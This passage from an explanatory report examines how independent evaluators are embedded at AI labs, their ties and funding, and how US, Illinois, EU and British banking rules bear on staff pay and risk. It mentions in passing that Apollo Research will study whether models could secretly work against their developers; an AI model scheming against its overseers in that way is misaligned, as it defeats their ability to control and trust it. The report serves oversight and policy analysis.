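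OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine one large training run, Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will look at the models' internal workings. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The company can't demand the removal of a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

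The evaluators depend on the labs in other ways. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business, to act as an evaluator. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. METR is in a stronger position, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Even a fully independent evaluator is limited by the science. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very hard to make sure results mean much outside the settings where people tested the model.

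None of these checks covers pay, judging by the published descriptions. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers in the one-page accord: controls on the models, an internal team that tests the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord leaves each company to find its own auditor and method.

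The Illinois law comes slightly closer. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal governance, among other subjects, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that a yearly audit must assess whether the developer complied and how good its internal controls are. If a lab put a rule about bonuses in its framework, the audit might cover it, but the summaries of the law don't mention any duty to include such a rule.

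The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models gives examples of a healthy attitude to risk, including incentives that discourage staff from taking excessive risks and encourage unbiased assessments. Companies sign the code voluntarily, and an example is much weaker than a requirement. A lab could follow this one with praise or a training course.

British banking offers a possible model for a stronger rule. Since October 2025, banks have had to consider a senior manager's performance against the regulator's priorities when setting that manager's bonus, so an outsider's view of the risks can affect pay. At an AI lab, evaluators would first need to know who can delay a release, what shares those people hold and how the lab decides their bonuses. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff, which would be a good opportunity for evaluators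 to ask.
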